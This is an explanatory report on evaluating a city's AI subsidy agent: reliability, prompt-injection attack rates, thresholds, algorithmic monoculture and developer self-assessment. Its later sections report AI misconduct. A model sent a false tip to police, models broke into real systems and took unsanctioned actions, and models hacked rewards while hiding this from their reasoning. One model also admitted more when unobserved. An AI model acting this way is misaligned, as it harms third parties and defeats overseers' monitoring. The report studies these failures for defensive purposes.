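| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

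The last column is the single-try rate raised to the power of 16. Every model did much better than that because its failures clustered on particular questions instead of occurring at random. The 66% calculated earlier for eight successes in a row is therefore too low for an agent whose errors cluster in the same way.

Across the models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall to questions that a model failed every time and half to questions with mixed results. This split limits how well an agency could catch errors by processing each claim three times and sending it to a caseworker if the decisions differ. That check would triple the computing needed and catch many of the erratic errors, but none of the errors that the agent makes every time.

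The researchers kept only questions that had made some model fail, so everyday questions should produce fewer errors. The test also didn't involve tools or longer tasks. People working without a calculator or other aids answered the original question in each group correctly 91% of the time, so a caseworker who serves as a backup may also make mistakes.

Misread images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which is a concern for an agent that reads photographs of energy bills. Longer reasoning didn't help much with these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high reasoning effort, its all-tries score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. The city would probably gain more by asking energy companies for the figures directly than by paying for extra computation.

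### Instructions hidden in the input

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on in the same form, so it may mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction. Security specialists call it indirect prompt injection when someone plants such a sentence in a bill, email or web page. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. The subsidy agent is an obvious target because it reads documents from strangers and pays out money.

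*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out a harmful action and concealed it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times and against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. They could see the whole conversation, which real attackers usually can't. Resistance depended more on the model's family and training than on its general ability, so the city can't assume that a more capable model is safer.

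Attack success rates can rise sharply with repeated attempts. VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted programming environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts. A fraudster who can submit a new bill every day can also make many attempts, so reports of success rates need to include the number of attempts and the setting.

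Later models have done much better. According to The Decoder, attacks on Claude Opus 5 in a browser failed in all 129 scenarios of Anthropic's own evaluation. On a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the previous model. Even if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, and attackers look for whatever the tests left out. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

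A low attack success rate can also result from an agent completing less of its work. *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark for hidden instructions, found that attacks compromised the agent in an average of 19.6% of attacked runs. The rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 was lower, at 8.4%, but its task success fell from 75% to 53% under attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of only 3.2%, but *INFUSE* warns against reading this as robustness because a cost limit cut the model's runs short. Testers therefore have to measure how many honest claims the agent still handles correctly during attacks.

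They should also count different attacks instead of total attempts. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, warns that a large collection of test attacks may be one attack repeated. If a supplier says its agent withstood 50,000 attacks but 49,000 of them used the same trick, that is weak evidence of resilience. In the research Zorz describes, training on more attacks even left agents easier to hijack.

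### Recovery and change

The catalogue by Lassiter and Bent includes a metric called multi-step task resilience, which divides the number of tasks in which the agent recovered from an early error by the number of all multi-step tasks. An agent can therefore score higher by making more early errors. An agent that makes 100 early errors in 1,000 claims and recovers from 80 scores 8%. An agent that makes ten and recovers from nine scores 0.9%, although it makes fewer errors and recovers from a larger share of them. Dividing by the number of early errors instead gives 80% and 90%, which ranks the two agents correctly.

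Their adaptability metric, the difference between performance with a few examples and with none, has a similar flaw. If a new style of energy bill arrives, an agent that improves from 60% to 85% after five examples gains 25 points. One that improves from 95% to 97% gains only two, yet the city would prefer it. The starting and final levels are more useful than the difference.

Both metrics concern what the agent does by itself. Pan and colleagues add measures for the organisation around it, including how long it takes to detect and repair a failure and how successfully it reverses the effects. Suppose the register starts delivering last year's incomes at 9 a.m. and someone notices at 1 p.m. An agent that handles 250 claims an hour could by then have decided 1,000 of them on old data. If the supplier repairs the register at 2 p.m. and the agent restarts by 2.30, it has met the city's one-hour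 limit for resuming work, but up to 1,000 households may still have the wrong subsidy. Recovery should therefore include finding and correcting those decisions.

Faster detection would limit the damage. Pan and colleagues list errors on sentinel cases, which have known answers, among the warning signs of a changed system. The city could query the register every ten minutes for an invented household with a known, regularly updated income. At 250 claims an hour, the city would then detect a wrong answer after at most about 42 claims. A single invented household could miss a fault that affects only some records, so the city would need several households of different kinds.

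Test results also go out of date. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence holds only for the configuration that produced it, and that any change to the model, instructions or tools requires new tests of the affected parts. Before each update, the city could run the same 300 claims through the old and new versions. If 12 decisions differ, a caseworker could review all 12 in under an hour and judge whether the update made them better or worse.

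### Thresholds for the subsidy agent

A resilience threshold should set a separate minimum for each type of test, because if results are averaged, a good result on reworded inputs can offset a bad result under attack. The figures below extend the city's earlier resilience requirement.

| Property | Test | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | 300 claims, five runs each | Same decision in all five runs for at least 98% of claims |
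| Rewording and new formats | 300 claims in four versions each | Right decision in all four versions for at least 95% of claims |
| Faults | Staged faults, including plausible wrong data | Agent decides fewer than 1% of affected claims, for each kind of fault |
| Hidden instructions | 100 clearly different attacks, up to 20 attempts each | No payment to an account outside the household's record; at least 90% of honest claims still handled correctly |
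| Severe harm | All tests and daily operation | Zero cases; one case stops the agent until someone has found the cause |
| Recovery | Staged faults | Detection within 15 minutes; normal work within 60 minutes of repair; all affected decisions corrected within two working days |
| Ordinary operation | Random sample of claims | Agent passes no more than 10% to a caseworker |

The city has to define severe harm in advance, for example as deleting a household's records, sending them to a stranger, or paying more than €500 without approval. It should also expect to make the list stricter as it removes supervision. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* argues that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work but unacceptable if it acts alone. This would justify looser standards for payments that a caseworker reviews, but only if the reviews catch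 errors. In the invented month described earlier, caseworkers caught 14% of the planted errors, so their reviews would justify very little loosening of the standards.

### When handing over counts as success

For Pan and colleagues, a system behaves reliably when it notices that it lacks evidence for a conclusion and passes the case to a person. Kelly and colleagues count every refusal as a failure, which lowered the all-tries score of Claude Opus 5.5 by 4.4 points. Both choices are sensible. The questions in *Humanity's First Exam* were harmless and answerable, so a refusal helped nobody, whereas an agent that can't obtain a household's income has good reason to stop.

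Testers can apply this distinction by deciding beforehand which test claims contain a reason to hand over to a caseworker, such as a failed register, contradictory documents or a suspicious instruction in a bill. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test claims contain such a reason, and the agent hands over 95 of them and 45 of the other 900. It has then handed over 95% of the claims that needed a caseworker and 5% of those that didn't.

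The handover must also happen before the agent acts, and somebody must be there to receive the claim. If the register fails on a day when 1,200 claims depend on it, the five caseworkers can decide 700 and the other 500 households have to wait. The agent has handled all 1,200 claims correctly, but the city's fallback has worked for only 700. The city should report the two figures separately, because a better model would not help the 500 households that have to wait.

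Declining to act on a claim is also different from rejecting it. If the register doesn't respond and the agent sends a household a letter saying it has no right to a subsidy, that is a wrong decision even though no money has moved. Waiting can do harm too if the energy company is about to cut off the household's supply. For households whose claims a caseworker approved last month, the agent could provisionally pay the same amount and let the city correct it later. The city would have to restrict this to known households and accounts, because otherwise anyone able to disrupt the register could do so to get paid.

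## Measuring ubiquity, or one agent deciding in many places

The subsidy agent's thresholds apply to a single city. Copying software costs almost nothing, so an agent that works well in one city may soon be working in 40. "Ubiquitous" can mean that an agent is available wherever people need it, runs in many processes at once, or makes a large share of all decisions of one kind. Deployers usually want the agent to be available and to save time. It then tends to end up making a large share of decisions without anyone choosing this, partly because few organisations can afford to build their own system, as *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) points out.

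### Metrics for each meaning

The figures in the table extend the invented example. They assume a country of 100 equally large cities, 40 of which use the agent.

| Meaning | Gain | Metric | Subsidy agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available wherever people need it | Nobody misses out because the office is far away or closed | Coverage: entitled households able to use the agent ÷ all entitled households | 48,000 ÷ 60,000 = 80% in one city |
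| | | Accessibility: claims finished ÷ claims started | 40,000 ÷ 44,000 = 91% in one month |
| Running in many processes at once | Less staff time per decision | Copies at work at the same moment | About eight in one city |
| | | Hours saved, minus hours spent on the agent | 83 a day in one city |
| Making a large share of decisions of one kind | The same treatment everywhere, and one repair for all | Share of all such decisions | 40% |
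| | | Concentration across deployers | 0.29 |

To calculate coverage, the city has to start from the income register or a household survey, because the agent's records contain only people who reached it. The 12,000 missing households may have no computer, or may not read the language of the form.

If 250 claims arrive in an hour and each takes two minutes, about eight copies of the agent run at once (250 × 2 ÷ 60). The agent saves caseworkers 100 hours of decisions a day, but they spend 12 hours on reviews and five on appeals, so the net saving is 83 hours. The Ukrainian university's estimate of hours saved did not subtract time spent on such work.

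Economists measure concentration by adding up the squares of the market shares. The result is the chance that two decisions picked at random came from the same supplier. Suppose 40 cities use this agent, 30 use a rival product, 20 use another, and the last ten each have their own staff decide. Concentration is then 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 10 × 0.01², or 0.29. If all three products run on the same underlying model, concentration by model is 0.9² + 10 × 0.01², or 0.81, which a regulator would miss if it counted only product names.

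The usual lists of metrics are little help to builders who want to measure ubiquity. Lassiter and Bent sort their metrics under five headings, none of which covers how widely deployers use an agent.

### Why scale changes the standard

If the agent gets 0.5% of its decisions wrong, it makes ten wrong decisions a day in one city and 400 a day across 40 cities. The larger total doesn't obviously call for a stricter standard, because each household still faces a one-in-200 risk of a wrong decision and each city has its own officials to correct its ten errors.

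Rare disasters become more frequent when more cities use the same agent. If the agent deletes a household's records once in a million claims, this will happen about once every two years in a city that handles 500,000 claims a year. Across forty such cities, it will happen about 20 times a year. Wider use also justifies spending more on prevention, since the same repair protects 40 times as many people.

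An average error rate also doesn't show when the errors happen. An agent that decides every claim correctly for 199 days and every claim wrongly on the 200th has an error rate of 0.5% too. If only one city uses the agent, that failure affects 2,000 households and neighbouring cities can lend caseworkers, but if 40 cities use it, 80,000 households are affected on the same day and none of those cities has caseworkers to spare.

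### One person refused everywhere

Errors can also fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose a subtenant applies for the energy subsidy, a rent allowance and a cheaper bus pass. If three unrelated systems each wrongly refuse 0.5% of applicants, the chance that all three wrongly refuse the subtenant is 0.005³, or one in eight million. If the same agent decides all three claims and cannot read letters from landlords, the chance may be as high as one in 200. Each office would report the same error rate in both cases. With a single agent, the subtenant could not get a second opinion by going to another office, or by appealing to an official who asks the same agent again.

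Algorithmic monoculture is the term researchers use when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of three companies that each wrongly reject two of ten excellent candidates. If all three reject the same two, those candidates get no offers, but if each rejects a different pair, every candidate gets at least one. Each company's error rate is 20% in both cases.

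*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measures this by dividing the observed share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. In data from Toups and colleagues, three commercial speech systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% on one set of 2,000 spoken commands. All three failed on 12.9% of the commands, nearly five times the 2.7% expected if their failures were independent (0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472).

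Improvements to AI products did little to help with cases that competing products also got wrong. Toups and colleagues followed commercial systems for speech, text and facial expressions from 2020 to 2022. When a system improved, these cases made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed but only 10% of those it did fix.

The best evidence about real decisions comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking. For each position, a model compared each applicant's play with that of at least 50 current employees and either recommended the applicant or did not. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people.

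Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied for ten. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if the decisions were independent, those figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. The researchers also found significantly more people rejected everywhere than chance would produce when they used each position's actual rejection rate. Nearly 36,000 people applied for four positions, but the figure for ten is based on only 522 people, about 21 of whom were rejected every time.

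Part of the excess may be deserved, since any sensible employer would turn down some of the weaker applicants. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate measure of applicants' quality. They compare their result with an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies and found that rejection everywhere was no more common than chance predicts. This comparison offers limited reassurance because the earlier researchers designed the applications to be equally appealing, so weak candidates whom everyone rejects could hardly show up in the data.

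Shared data may matter as much as shared models. The company stored each applicant's results and reused them for up to 330 days, so one bad session could count against someone in every application they made during that time. But when the researchers had 495 of the models assess 939 of the applicants, every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. In a simulation, people had to apply for 25 positions before fewer than one in 1,000 were rejected for all of them, compared with ten positions if the decisions had been independent.

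### Do different language models give different answers?

Deployers that avoid sharing a model by buying from different companies may still get many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models in pairs on one set of multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random errors would have coincided a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

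They also had 20 models rank CVs for simulated employers, and each employer interviewed its top quarter. If all the employers used one model, the same quarter would get every interview and 75% of applicants would get none. With 20 employers using varied models, the share without an interview fell to about 20%, still far above the 0.3% (0.75²⁰) expected if the rankings were independent.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) studied ten newer models with downloadable weights. Each model repeatedly chose between two candidates for a job. They varied one candidate's name and graduation year to signal race, sex and age, and counted that candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. This happened in 5.6% of cases before post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, and in 17.3% after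 it.

Some of the increase reflects better judgement, as Bone and colleagues found that post-trained models paid more attention to qualifications. Ten flawless judges would always agree on the better candidate, so they would exclude half of all candidates, while ten judges tossing coins would exclude about 1%. The age gap is harder to justify, because the post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones with the same qualifications. An audit of one employer's model could reveal its bias against older people, but would not show whether nine other employers' models share it.

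### The case for a single system

A single agent has advantages for the 40 cities. Two identical households on either side of a city boundary get the same answer. When someone finds that the agent misreads landlords' letters, one repair fixes the problem in every city. An assessor has one system to study instead of 40.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, go further and doubt that monoculture excludes more people at all. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people go without a job whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. An employer whose first choice has gone elsewhere takes the next person on the list, so one rejection does not lead to rejection everywhere. Using different algorithms can also leave people out, because a candidate whom every algorithm ranks second may get no job if each employer has a different favourite. Hedden and Raghavan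 add that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when outcomes depend on one ranking.

In another simulation by Kim and colleagues, with 60 applicants and 30 jobs, people who found work got jobs they liked more when all employers used the same model. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job with the shared model, but multiplied it by seven when employers chose at random. The shared model therefore gave less of an advantage to people with the time to apply everywhere.

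Employers may still be worse off using a shared algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate than what each user had before. Independent judgements together contain information that a shared algorithm discards. Hedden and Raghavan accept this point and suggest combining several algorithms into one, though they are unsure whether that is practical.

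For subsidies, the argument about fixed numbers mostly fails. If one candidate loses a job, another gets it, but if the agent wrongly refuses a household, no other household gets the money unless the city has a fixed budget and spends all of it. Hedden and Raghavan themselves note that variety gives people more chances when everyone above a set score succeeds. Loans and bank accounts often work this way too.

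The advantage for audits also depends on breaking results down, because overall figures can hide disparities. Across all pymetrics positions, Black applicants' recommendation rate was above four-fifths of the most favoured group's, the usual threshold in American practice for suspecting discrimination. But 10.6% of individual positions fell significantly below that threshold for Black applicants, and these positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. An assessor of the subsidy agent would likewise need a separate sample from each city and each kind of claim. It would be sensible for the 40 cities to share the rules and the software but keep the second opinion separate.

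### Designing for many copies

A staged release limits how many people a new fault can reach. Suppose an update makes the agent misread one energy company's bills and wrongly refuse one claim in 1,000. If the supplier installs it in one city and people there take ten working days to notice, 20 households will be affected. If the supplier installs it in 40 cities at once, complaints will arrive faster, but there will be 240 wrongful refusals after just three days. The trial city has to resemble the others, because the fault would never appear in a city where nobody buys from that energy company. Urgent security repairs need a faster release process.

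A fault that goes unnoticed for four hours can affect 1,000 decisions in one city, but 40,000 if all 40 cities share it. Limiting how many copies of the agent run at once reduces the number of decisions affected. Halving a city's copies from eight to four would increase the time needed for the day's 2,000 claims from eight hours to 16. Few households would notice the difference, because software can work in the evening, but people would have to be on duty then to watch it.

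Someone must be able to halt all copies at once, and each city must be able to halt its own. Halting all copies would add 1,300 claims a day to the backlog in each city, or 52,000 across all 40, so the supplier should also be able to return to the previous version or stop only the affected kind of claim. The switch that halts all copies needs protection, because an attacker who controlled it could stop payments in all 40 cities. An ordinary outage would have the same effect.

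Using different models in different cities limits the size of a single failure, but a household still deals with only one of them. For the household, it matters more that whoever hears its appeal does not rely on the agent that refused it. Adding more models to the appeal brings less than one might expect. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give a formula for how many independent opinions n reviewers provide when their errors have a correlation of ρ:

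independent opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten reviewers are worth 1.8 independent opinions, and adding more can't raise that above two. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Three such models would be worth about 1.2 opinions. These figures probably overstate the problem for other kinds of decisions, because an event that surprises everyone gives every forecaster the same error. A caseworker who looks at the original documents is likely to give a better second opinion than another model, though people also tend to miss the same things. On the medical images that Toups and colleagues examined, dermatologists tended to be right or wrong on the same cases even more than the models did.

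Finally, a public register can show where the agent is used. The city's list of processes is a start, but a useful register would cover all deployers and give, for each process, the agent's version, its underlying model, the monthly number of decisions and refusals, and a contact person. Readers would need the underlying model to discover that three rival products share one, and the number of decisions to distinguish a trial with 50 claims from a service with 40,000. The register would also show attackers which cities share a weakness, so technical details that help only attackers should go to the regulator alone.

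### Why outsiders can seldom count

Calculating an agent's share of decisions requires knowing how many it made and how many were made in total, including by people. A household whose claim is refused sees only its own letter. A city knows its own total, and the supplier may know how many cities have bought the product but not how many claims each city lets the agent decide.

Public counts therefore use substitutes. The *2025 AI Agent Index* tracks product releases, internet searches and academic papers, which measure interest. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) collected 177,436 publicly available tools for agents and found download figures for about a quarter of them. Tools that change something, rather than read or analyse data, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. A download shows that someone installed a tool, but not how often the tool runs.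 The subsidy agent's private connection to the payment system would not appear in such data. A trial with the UK's financial authorities nevertheless used Stein's method to monitor tools that let agents make payments.

Surveys also provide little data on how widely each agent is used. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) covers 306 people who build agents, but only 35 responses included the number of users. Fifteen of those reported hundreds of users, and nine reported between tens of thousands and more than a million a day. User counts are also a poor guide to activity. On one research computing cluster, agents were 19.5% of observed users but submitted 55.8% of the jobs, according to *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026).

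Even the company that runs a model sees only part of what its customers' agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through the company's models. The researchers could not reliably tell which requests belonged to the same piece of work, or see whether the financial trades an agent ordered took place. One subsidy claim might produce a dozen tool calls, so counting calls would not show how many decisions agents had made.

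Bommasani and colleagues could measure rejection across employers because pymetrics had given each applicant a single identifier and agreed to share the data. They still could not see whom the employers hired.

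## What a developer's own assessment can and cannot show

Most of what a city knows about the subsidy agent before it signs a contract comes from the software firm that sells it. The firm has tested the agent, and another company has tested its own model, which the agent runs on. These are self-assessments, and so is any later review the city does of its own use of the agent. Self-assessments are usually the first check on an agent and often the only one.

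### How developers assess their own agents

The simplest method is a checklist, in which someone at the firm answers questions such as whether the agent has a named owner and whether an official can stop it. This takes a few hours and catches obvious omissions, but it works badly when the questions are vague. Sifakis criticises public and private institutions for publishing AI requirements, often without the methods needed to validate them.

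A developer's staff test an agent by running it on prepared tasks, attacking it themselves and scoring the results. Developers of large models summarise such tests in a system card, published with the model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report of more than 90 pages, covers help with weapons and cyberattacks, manipulation of people and loss of human control, among other risks. A city whose agent ran on this model would still learn little from it about how the agent treats subtenants, because that also depends on instructions, tools and registers that Google did not test.

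An incident review begins after something has gone wrong. Staff search transcripts (records of past runs) for similar cases, look for the cause and decide whom to tell. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is an example. Anthropic publishes such reviews in addition to its system cards and the risk reports it issues every three to six months.

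### What insiders can do

Insiders can see how an agent came to behave as it does and can act on what they find the same day. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They saw this as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high score without doing the task. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), they discarded three days of training, changed the training tasks and resumed from an earlier copy. Someone testing only the finished model could have found the notes but would have had to guess their cause.

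In April, the company stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them as faulty. It later trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating, to find out what its quality checks were preventing. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The company's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. Only someone with the training tasks, the training software and a spare model to train can run this experiment.

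Internal testing also helps keep sensitive details secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for outside audits but accepts that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential. The subsidy agent's rules for spotting forged bills would help a forger, and an internal team can test them without showing them to anyone new. The team also needs no contract or security clearance, so it can test and release an urgent repair on the same day.

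### What developers publish

Outsiders see only what the developer decides to publish. The *2025 AI Agent Index* records 45 kinds of information about each of 30 prominent agents, using public documents and correspondence with the developers. The compilers found no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy had a published safety evaluation of the agent's own behaviour.

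Despite these gaps, some developers may have tested their agents thoroughly and kept the results private. But a buyer can't distinguish them from developers that never tested or that disliked what they found. Published results have a similar weakness. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies seldom disclose the exact conditions of a test or whether they softened or withheld negative findings.

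The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led from Stanford University, covers the companies that develop the underlying models. Its 2025 edition scored 13 of them on 100 indicators, with one point for each item disclosed. The average was 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. IBM's score suggests that companies could disclose most of this information if they chose to, although one that sells mainly to other businesses may have more reason to be open.

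The average had been 58 a year earlier. Part of the 18-point fall may be due to new indicators and newly included companies, so it doesn't establish that the same companies became that much more secretive. Both indexes also measure disclosure, not safety, so a developer could score well by publishing alarming results in full.

### Faults that come to light late

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched the description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They did not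 prohibit submitting forms, so a reviewer checking the run against the list of banned actions could easily have approved it.

Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip, on 28 September, and another nine to tell the police, on 7 October. Telling them immediately after the discovery would have removed only a small part of the delay. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the company shut down the process responsible, added a validation step for future tests and turned off internet access in all internal testing.

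The two sides also judged the incident by different standards. Anthropic wrote that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". The police called the delay "unacceptable" and pointed out that their own safeguards had limited the damage by flagging the tip as spam. A developer that grades severity by actual harm will give itself credit for harm that other people's safeguards prevented.

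An earlier search had also missed an incident. In July, Anthropic looked through about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. In August, while assembling records for METR, a non-profit evaluator, staff noticed that the search had overlooked a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The company found no other case as severe, but nobody knows how many incidents both searches missed.

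One reason for such delays is that Anthropic monitored only some of its high-risk tests as they ran. For the rest, it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. If a firm reviews a random 5% of its agent's runs, it has a 95% chance of missing a fault that occurs in a single run. Even a flagged fault may be ignored. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms.

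Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. In the incidents, the models were solving security exercises in what their instructions described as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had never tested an exercise that had no permitted solution and also gave mixed signs of whether it was real. Developers test for the failures they can imagine, and the same oversight can affect both the agent and its tests. For example, a programmer who forgot about subtenants will probably also leave them out of the test claims.

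### The agent's account of its reasons

To find out why an agent did something, developers often read the reasoning it wrote beforehand. Training can make this reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

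In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, Cheng (2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report. During training, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that happened without any mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

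If the number of hacks rose in proportion to the signs of hacking, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Mentioned hacks would have fallen from 89 to 80, while unmentioned ones would have risen from 11 to 46. A developer who counted only the mentions would have reported an improvement, even though the model was cheating more and leaving about four times as many hacks unmentioned.

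The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change. The mistake also seems easy to make, because Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on the model's reasoning in a fraction of its own training runs.

Even without such an accident, a developer can put too much trust in what a model writes. In July, Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real systems, apparently because they believed they were in a simulation, as they had repeatedly written in their reasoning. In September, the company wrote that it should not have relied on that reasoning alone. Its researchers had restarted Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence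 to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers asked it about possible harm, it admitted more if they told it that no outside observer would see the answers.

The same reasoning also caused one of the company's automated monitors to miss the incident in a later test, by leading it to treat the environment as simulated. Changing the evidence and watching what the agent does is a better method than asking it for reasons. For example, a tester can give it pairs of claims that differ only in the surname.

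### Changing the standard or choosing the metric

A developer also decides what counts as an error. In the city's invented month, a second decision on a sample of refused claims implied that about 5.2% of refusals were wrong, while appeals had reversed only 0.25%. If the software firm used second decisions to count errors last year and appeals this year, it could report that wrongful refusals had fallen by 95% without changing the agent. The Ukrainian university's bonus figures improved partly for this reason. Each definition is defensible, but readers can't see the switch in a table that labels both figures "wrongful refusals". A buyer can ask the firm to score at least one year by both methods.

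Choosing which honest results to report has a similar effect. Suppose the agent decides 90% of claims correctly and the firm tests it on five different sets of 100 claims. The best of the five results will average about 93%. Or suppose the firm releases an update that changes nothing and compares it with the old version on ten unrelated metrics, each with a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one metric shows an improvement is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

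A developer's assessment can mislead without anyone lying. Sifakis notes that terms such as "responsible AI" feature prominently in large technology companies' marketing campaigns. If a marketing department asks an engineer for the strongest figure to use in such a campaign, that figure may be accurate but unrepresentative. Laws that require an assessment don't automatically solve the problem, since their scope can also be too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* makes this criticism of New York City's 2021 law on hiring tools.

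### Developers published these cases themselves

Google and Anthropic could fairly reply that critics know about many of these faults only because the companies disclosed them. A company that searches 481 million transcripts and publishes what it finds deserves more trust than one that publishes nothing. If buyers punish every admission, developers will search less. Some of the admissions also reflected badly on the developer, as when Anthropic withdrew its first explanation after only a few weeks.

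Outsiders nevertheless contributed more to these disclosures than the reply suggests. Anthropic began its July search after OpenAI disclosed an incident, and it noticed the gap in that search while preparing records for METR. A statement by the Philadelphia police contains the dates that show how long the false tip went unnoticed.

In another case, an outside tester published first. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions during its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October, reports such actions in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a configuration error could not explain this case.

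Published failures come from developers that were looking for them. They don't show how many faults these developers missed, or that competitors that publish no failures have fewer faults. A buyer comparing two suppliers should therefore count a well-documented failure partly in the supplier's favour, because it shows that the supplier looks for faults and reports them. If a supplier has published no failures, the buyer should ask how it looked for them.

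### Making a self-assessment useful to others

A developer can do much to make its results more credible before any outsider gets access to the agent. The most effective step is to write a test plan and give it to someone else before running the test, which prevents the firm from choosing the metric or the threshold after seeing the results. For the subsidy agent, the plan for one test could look like this:

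| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the agent wrongly refuse fewer than 2% of valid claims from subtenants, and fewer than 2% from homeowners? |
| Version | Agent, model, instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards, each with a version number or date |
| Cases | 300 valid invented claims from each group, written by the city's caseworkers |
| Runs | One per claim, with no repeats |
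| Pass mark | At most one wrongful refusal in each group |
| Exclusions | Only claims interrupted by a fault in the test equipment; the firm lists each one |
| Publication | All results within 30 days, whatever they are |

The firm passes if it finds no more than one wrongful refusal in a sample of 300. If the true rate were 2%, the chance of finding one or none would be less than 2%. The chance of finding two or fewer would be more than 5%, so if the firm found two, it could not claim 95% confidence that its true rate is below 2%.

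A firm could still cheat by running the test privately until the agent passed and only then submitting the plan. The city can make this harder by writing the claims after it has received both the plan and the version of the agent to be tested. Plans should also allow for unexpected problems. If the firm discovers halfway through the test that the agent cannot read one energy company's new bills, it should investigate, report this separately and explain any departure from the plan.

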